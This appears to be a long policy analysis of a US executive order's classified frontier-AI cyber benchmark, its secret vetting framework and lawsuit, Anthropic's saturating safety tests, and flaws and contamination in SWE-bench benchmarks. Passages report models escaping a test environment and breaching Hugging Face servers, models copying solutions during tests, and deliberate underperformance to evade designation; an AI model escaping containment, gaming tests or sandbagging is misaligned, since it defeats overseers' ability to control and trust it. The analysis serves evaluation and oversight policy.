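Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" and determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. The three lead the work and consult the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others. The order doesn't define "covered frontier model" in any other way. It doesn't name any tests, give a passing score or set a timetable for updates, although the word "maintain" implies that agencies will revise the benchmark.

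Under the section, "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" in consultation with other officials. The determination could be the choice of threshold or the decision that a particular model meets it. On either reading, the Director presumably judges individual models, because the section gives that job to nobody else.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold.

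Section 3(b) requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The government has access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than that. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

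### Voluntary on paper

Designation triggers no legal duty. The order does not require developers to submit models and sets no penalty for those that don't. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, states that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that the directive led it to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first use of that export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on June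 30.

OpenAI also came under pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The models debuted on July 9.

Critics with different politics have therefore called the arrangement licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

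The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Both episodes show that officials will restrict a release by other means. But they happened before the framework existed, so they don't show that a company will face such restrictions if it declines to take part. No company can rule that out, though, and the fear of losing a product launch at ninety minutes' notice may be enough to make companies cooperate.

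The voluntary arrangement may also protect a company less than a licensing system would. A company can usually appeal if it is refused a licence, but if it has agreed to delay a release, there is no refusal to appeal. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no enforceable rights for anyone.

### What is known of the framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline but would not disclose its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to see the text. "Just because things are unclassified", the official told reporters, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

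Companies saw the document at a White House meeting the next day but could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that attendees were essentially relying on memory.

Public accounts of the framework come from people familiar with the process. Nolan writes that it reportedly covers closed-source models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would review each model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access by the company's own employees.

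The framework appears to exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption would put the leading Chinese open-weight models outside the review.

If these accounts are right, the framework departs from the order. Section 3(a) defines a covered model by its result on a cyber test, but whether a model is closed-source is unrelated to its ability. An open-weight model with the same score could be more dangerous, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release. "State-of-the-art" also suggests a relative threshold, like the EU's.

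The agencies may use these criteria as a filter and then apply the benchmark. Alternatively, the benchmark may so far play little part in deciding which models are designated. The official's August statement was about the framework, and the government does not seem to have said publicly that the benchmark itself is finished. In September, one source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling industry "you know when you're making" a new frontier model.

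### The lawsuit over disclosure

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on access to government records. On September 1 it sued four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but expressly not for the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The trigger would therefore stay secret even if the group won completely.

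On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office sent Protect Democracy a letter and an index of 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them as exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, a draft executive order on AI security, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

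The first of the 28 messages is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework. If "covered model" means the same in the index as in the order, officials were treating at least one model as covered before the benchmark was due.

The letter gives several reasons for secrecy:

- Disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is the government's ground for withholding the framework and the messages under the exemption for national security.
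- The choice of trusted partners draws on confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes.
- A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the material.
- Some records fall under the protections for presidential communications, internal deliberation or legal advice.

The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified, so citing it seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been imprecise. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the exemptions.

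### The position in December 2026

The framework remains unpublished, and the administration has since added a separate agreement. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). This agreement is also nonbinding. It applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no benchmark to decide whom it covers.

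Two bills in Congress would make federal oversight more formal. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight under civilian control. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3.

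### What secrecy protects

None of the reasons in the October letter concerns the quality of the test. But the best argument for keeping a trigger benchmark secret is that secrecy makes the scores harder to game.

Contamination and deliberate training on the test both become much harder if the tasks never leave a classified system. Sending the tasks through a company's ordinary online service would put them on the company's servers, so the government needs to run the model on its own machines or in a sealed environment. The reported restrictions on employees' access would help keep the tasks from the company, whether or not officials intended them to prevent contamination.

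Repeated testing can also reveal a secret threshold. If a developer could submit a new version every week and learn whether it qualified, it could gradually weaken the model until the result changed, which would show roughly where the threshold was. Nolan reports that companies were told to submit models close to launch instead of early checkpoints (copies saved during training). This would limit the number of attempts.

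There is more reason to keep cyber tests secret than mathematics tests, because a realistic cyber task might use a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing the task would help attackers and could reveal what the NSA knows about other countries' systems.

Secrecy also makes updates fast. Section 3 requires no public notice or consultation, so officials could replace a saturated test as soon as they had a better one, without waiting the months that an EU delegated act takes.

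But keeping the benchmark secret does little to stop a developer from making a model underperform on purpose. A developer can make a model bad at hacking in general without knowing the questions. It could train the model to refuse such tasks, or submit it with safeguards that block them. Testers would need a version without those safeguards, and enough time and computing power to draw out what it can do. In a voluntary system, a developer can avoid designation even more easily by not submitting the model.

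### What secrecy costs

Because the order's benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, whereas it could check a compute threshold or public benchmarks itself. It may get the answer only shortly before launch, when a delay of 30 days or more would be most disruptive. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a favoured company could know much better than a new competitor where the threshold lies.

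Secrecy also hides mistakes. In the EU exercise, the published table showed DeepSeek-R1 doing worse than guessing, so any reader could see that something had gone wrong. If the NSA's testers made a similar error with a new kind of model, they might record the model as harmless, and nobody outside could notice.

Outside researchers also cannot tell what the test leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy points out that the independent evaluators studying this failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it.

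A change in the threshold would be just as hard to see. Suppose a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks and a threshold of 120. In September one company's model completes 125 and becomes a covered frontier model. In November officials raise the threshold to 140, and a competitor's model completes 130 and does not qualify. An outsider who knew only the two decisions would conclude that the second model was worse at hacking, although it was better. The officials may have raised the threshold because defences had improved or because the competitor had lobbied them, and the public record would look the same in both cases.

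Other safety regimes are more open to outside scrutiny. Tech Policy Press compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

These drawbacks would matter more if Congress made the review mandatory, because a company could reasonably object to being penalized for crossing a threshold that the government refused to disclose. The problem is milder in a voluntary system, except to the extent that critics are right that the system amounts to de facto licensing.

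Much of this secrecy isn't needed to protect the tasks. The government could publish the date of each version, the types of task, the rules for running them, the estimated error and the number of models designated, and could announce when the threshold changes. Some industry test suites already combine hidden prompts with public rules. Publishing the threshold itself is riskier, because a developer would then know how far to underperform. But it would still be hard for a developer to score just below the threshold without seeing the tasks.

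### Liu's case for independent assessors

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), accepts that the benchmark will remain classified and focuses on who runs it. She objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The official best placed to discover a flaw in the standard is the one who approved it. The order's wording is less definite than she suggests, since several agencies develop the benchmark together and the Director must consult others. But they are all in the executive branch, so her point about outside validation holds.

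Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, and concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost. She would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

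This would probably help most with technical errors. A second team could repeat the tests with different prompts and tools, and question a result as odd as DeepSeek-R1's. It would do less against political pressure, because the centers, though independent of the developers, depend on government contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Congress could reduce their dependence on the government by requiring the assessors to report any disagreement with the NSA, and every change to the threshold, directly to its intelligence committees.

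## Company safety frameworks whose tests were outgrown

The US government has published no results from its classified benchmark, but AI companies have tied safeguards to capability tests since 2023 and have published many of the scores. The companies set these rules in their safety frameworks, which several states now require large developers to publish. A framework describes capabilities that would be dangerous without extra protection, and the company commits to adding that protection once a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

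Anthropic's models outgrew many of the tests used under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By February 2026, the company could no longer use most of its quick tests to show that its newest model lacked dangerous capabilities, and had to base that judgment on other evidence.

### How a test rules a capability out

The policy sets capability thresholds, which describe in words what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. In 2025 they included:

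- CBRN-3: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.
- CBRN-4: the model can substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.
- AI R&D-4: the model can do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

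Testers can't let someone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they use substitute tasks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model and its tests, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" from "rule-in" tests. A model that scores below the limit set for a rule-out test presumably lacks the dangerous capability. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, which is much harder and usually takes a trial with people.

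Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous capability but not that it has one. A model that can't answer questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so a low score is good evidence that the model isn't dangerous yet, provided that the testers drew out its full ability. A model that answers the questions well may still give bad advice about the laboratory work, so a score above the limit mostly means that the test has stopped being useful.

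Anthropic used the experts' average score of 22.1% on a virology exam as the limit for its models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded that score, yet Anthropic judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 capability threshold to release it with only baseline safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the stricter safeguards that the CBRN-3 threshold requires. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but had not confirmed that it had.

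In one trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 or less and significantly higher at 5 or more.

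Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3. That seems right, because the uplift would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and chance could easily produce such a difference in groups this small.

No model could have reached the upper limit, an uplift of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, the highest possible result was 0.75. With this control group, the trial could help to clear a model but could not have shown that one was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

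The other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have helped rule out CBRN-3, and a score above 80% would have suggested that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on only 17, well short of the threshold of 27. Some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

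Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires the stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Claude Sonnet 4, which was less capable and had an uplift of 1.70, kept the baseline safeguards.

### The tests that ran out in 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated tests for AI research and largely saturated those for CBRN-4. These are some of the results:

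| Threshold | Test | Result that would help rule it out | Opus 4.6 | What Anthropic relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Two long virology tasks | Below 50% | 79% and 90% | ASL-3 safeguards, already in place |
| CBRN-3 | Virology exam | Below 22.1% | 48.3% | ASL-3 safeguards, already in place |
| CBRN-4 | Six computational biology tasks | Below a limit set for each task | Above the limit on all six | Trials with people and expert testers |
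| CBRN-4 | Trial in writing a virology protocol | At least 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 6.6 errors | This trial, which had not saturated |
| AI R&D-4 | Making a piece of code run faster | Less than 300 times faster | 427 times faster | A staff survey |

In the protocol trial, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to help them write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered this figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. The change makes it easier to clear a model, since the result now counts against it only if users average fewer than 1.8 critical errors. It didn't affect Opus 4.6, whose users averaged more than 4.5. But a company subject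 to a legal trigger would have an interest in making such a change, so the law should give that decision to someone else.

People using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors, 5.6 on average, but they had four days instead of three. A regulator would have to standardize trial conditions before it could compare models this way.

Few developers seem to have run trials like these. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three other companies. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

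The coding result depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one, which was apparently the 190 listed in *Section 2*, an online summary of a later system card. If a law set the limit at 300, the same model would be below it with the standard scaffold and well above it with the experimental one, so the law would also have to specify the scaffold or require the best one available.

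With the automated tests saturated, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools could probably enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, confirms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on this survey.

That is thin evidence, because the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and Anthropic had deliberately included staff who weren't the model's heaviest users and may have known less about what it could do. Some respondents also thought that a powerful enough scaffold would bring the model close to the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees that ASL-3 was enough for the release but argues that the system for deciding this has broken down, though he considers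 other companies' systems worse.

Besides using the survey, Anthropic (2026) published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, because ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Models that cross AI R&D-4 need such a report and ASL-3 security, and Opus 4.6 already had that security. Anthropic had therefore taken the main precautions for the threshold without having to be sure whether the model had crossed it.

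Anthropic did not do the same for CBRN-4. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty", and it did not apply the next level of safeguards. It had left those safeguards largely undefined, which made them of little use as a precautionary default.

### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic's first policy specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 the company instead began to require an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, based on whatever evidence was available. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A public agency that had to consult on every new test would be even slower than the board.

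Anthropic rewrote its policy more radically in February 2026, later in the same month that it released Opus 4.6. Its announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. The new policy no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need. In it, Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

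The threshold for AI research also changed. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. That is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". However, a separate threshold now covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and it can apply to less capable models.

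Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has abandoned this and other commitments. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

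Both views have some force, but the dispute would be different if the policy were law. Anthropic could rewrite its thresholds when they became hard to apply, whereas a company covered by a statute would have to wait for the legislature or regulator to change them. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must submit safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. Those bodies would still need a rule for choosing the developers.

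### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, instead bases its thresholds on outcomes. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compares this method with the more common capability thresholds. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios.

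Defining a threshold by a scenario has the advantage that the scenario can stay the same while the tests change, and a high score on a virology exam would not by itself put a model over the threshold. But someone still has to find out whether the model makes the scenario possible. The quick tests for this can saturate, as Anthropic's did, and the informative ones are still slow trials with people.

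Read literally, the word "uniquely" means that a model does not cross the threshold if another available tool would help an attacker just as much. Once one company had released a dangerous model, its competitors could release equally dangerous ones without crossing their own thresholds. Anthropic measured its models' help with weapons against the tools available in 2023, so its standard did not weaken as other companies' models improved. A law should probably also use a fixed comparison rather than a purely relative one.

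### When a legal test runs out

A capability test can show that a model is below the threshold, show that it is above, or fail to settle the question. A law therefore needs a default for the third case. The duties could apply only once someone shows that the model has the dangerous capability (a permissive default), or they could apply until the developer shows that it doesn't (a precautionary default). If the law states neither, companies and regulators will argue about which applies just when a more capable model is ready for release.

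The main argument for a precautionary default is that tests saturate because models have improved, so a permissive default would lift the duties from the most capable models as soon as the test became too easy for them. It would also give developers, who usually know their models best and could help build a harder test, a reason to delay.

The possible costs are also very unequal. If the duties cost $5 million per model and would prevent $10 billion of damage from a dangerous one, they would be worth imposing on any model with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous.

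The objection is that a saturated test catches more and more harmless models, because small, cheap models eventually pass it too. For most of them, the chance of danger may be far below 1 in 2,000. A law that relied on the virology exam alone would have put Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the stricter regime, although Anthropic had good reason to think it didn't belong there.

The burden on such models would be real. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, which a startup would find much harder to afford than Anthropic did. It also includes classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content, but sometimes block legitimate work too. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and building advanced AI, and that Anthropic warns its precautions could inappropriately hinder the model's performance.

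Precautions also tend to last. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Fourteen months later, its policy was to maintain or strengthen them. A temporary precaution can easily become permanent because, as tests saturate, it becomes harder to prove that a model lacks a capability.

A precautionary default still seems better for frontier models, but the duties should depend on how strong the evidence is. While the test is inconclusive, the law could require further testing, a published risk analysis and narrow filters on the most dangerous topics. The most expensive security measures could wait for positive evidence, such as results from a trial with people or a serious incident. Incidents can provide evidence when test scores are uninformative. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low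 rather than very low", a change that its August 2026 risk report links to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Vetted users could also have exemptions. Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners.

Developers of weaker models would need an inexpensive way to qualify for exemption from the duties, such as comparing a new model with one that has already been assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does something similar, starting from the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. A regulator could exempt a small company's model without a new trial if it was clearly weaker than a reference model known to be safe. But this needs a benchmark that still separates the two models, and any mistake about the reference model would carry over to every model cleared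 by the comparison.

The regulator should also choose the replacement test. If developers chose it, they could escape the default by picking a task so hard that even a dangerous model would fail it.

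## SWE-bench Verified and the working life of a benchmark

A regulator replacing a worn-out test will want to know how long the new one is likely to last. One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later, in February 2026, after finding that many tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had used it in its safety framework as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously.

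### How a task works

Each task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone reported a problem on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and a programmer fixed it and added automated tests. The benchmark gives a model the report and the code from before the repair. The model edits the code without seeing the tests.

Two groups of tests grade the result. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, which checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both groups.

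This makes grading automatic, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that works just as well. In one task from the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, the bug was reported as a setting that had no effect. The tests required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

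OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove tasks like this. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. If a law had set its threshold at 25%, the change of benchmark alone would have brought GPT-4o under it.

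### The scores

| Date | Leading score |
|---|---|
| August 2024 (GPT-4o) | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | 80.9% |
| Later in 2026 (an Anthropic model) | 93.9% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because developers did not all run the same tasks. GPT-5's score covers 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which runs 484 in its own tests. Scores in those tests rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026. The choice of scaffold made an even larger difference in 2024, when GPT-4's results on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%.

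Leading scores rose by about 42 points in the first year and by only six in the next six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models had stopped improving or the remaining tasks were at fault.

### What the audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

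The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description hadn't requested. One programmer had fixed three problems at once. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three.
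- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The benchmark's overall share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Some of those may have the opposite fault, with tests that accept poor work. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the automatic grader, on tasks covering 19% of the benchmark, and reported that many would not be merged into the main code. A SWE-bench Verified score can therefore be too low or too high, because the tests can reject good repairs and accept bad ones, and these errors may not cancel out.

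In an earlier, more favourable review, Epoch AI was "confident" that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because each project's maintainers had accepted the original repair. But their acceptance is weak evidence that the repair's tests match the description a model later receives. By September 2026 Epoch AI's page labelled the benchmark "Flawed" but still gave the old estimate.

### How OpenAI showed that models had seen the answers

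OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. If memorization explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score.

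OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall the benchmark's tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, solution and tests, and had it question the other models over 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. Another model judged how much specific information they revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and repair from its identification number alone.

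GPT-5 was given the solutions, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another judge model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how much this affected its score. The examples also do not show that any company deliberately trained on the benchmark, because the repairs are in the projects' public histories, where a model could learn them without seeing SWE-bench. OpenAI warned of this risk when it released the benchmark.

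### Why a rule about top scores would have missed it

The EU capability score, which the Joint Research Centre (2025) published on October 14, would have relied partly on SWE-bench Verified. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested running only 50 representative tasks. By OpenAI's figures, about eight of those would have been faulty.

The proposal's saturation rule would have required three models to reach 99% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, about 18 points lower, and even a score of 93.9% would have fallen short.

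Lowering the ceiling to allow for faulty tasks would not have helped much either. If the regulator had known about all 82 and treated them as impossible, the ceiling would have been 83.6%, and the rule would have required three models to score at least 82.6%. None had. Later in the year a model scored 93.9%, well above that supposed ceiling, so it must have solved at least 50 or so of the 82 tasks. It may have memorized the answers or guessed what the tests required, or some of the tasks may have been less faulty than OpenAI thought.

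A regulator would do better to audit the tasks themselves on a fixed schedule. It could review the tasks that leading models fail, as OpenAI did, and add a random sample of the ones they pass to catch tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's audit required at least 828 individual reviews. If each took two hours at $100 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $166,000, which a national regulator could afford every six months.

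The regulator should also do this itself instead of waiting for a developer's announcement. OpenAI competed on the benchmark it was judging, and a company can have commercial reasons to retire a test on which it is behind or keep one on which it leads. Those reasons would be stronger if legal duties depended on the test.

### The successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research group, moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro to measure advanced coding ability more clearly, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

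Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken, and panels of five engineers found 249. The leading score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if only 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones.

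Some models had also looked up answers during the test rather than remembering them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the projects' later history and cutting off network access. A legal testing protocol would need the same precautions.

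SWE-Bench Pro's failure is more worrying for a benchmark trigger than that of SWE-bench Verified, the test it was meant to replace. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong with SWE-bench Verified and found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but still recommended a test with a higher proportion of faulty tasks. A regulator that needed a replacement quickly could easily make the same mistake. Both benchmarks took their tasks from public software projects, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

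### How long benchmarks last

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects, has lasted somewhat longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. Tool use may account for part of the gain.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That leaves less than a third of the scale for improvement, whereas scores on the original exam started near zero. Removing bad questions makes scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the remaining questions harder.

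*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, and many others never came into wide use. Progress often came in unforeseen bursts, which makes it hard to plan replacements by extending a trend line.

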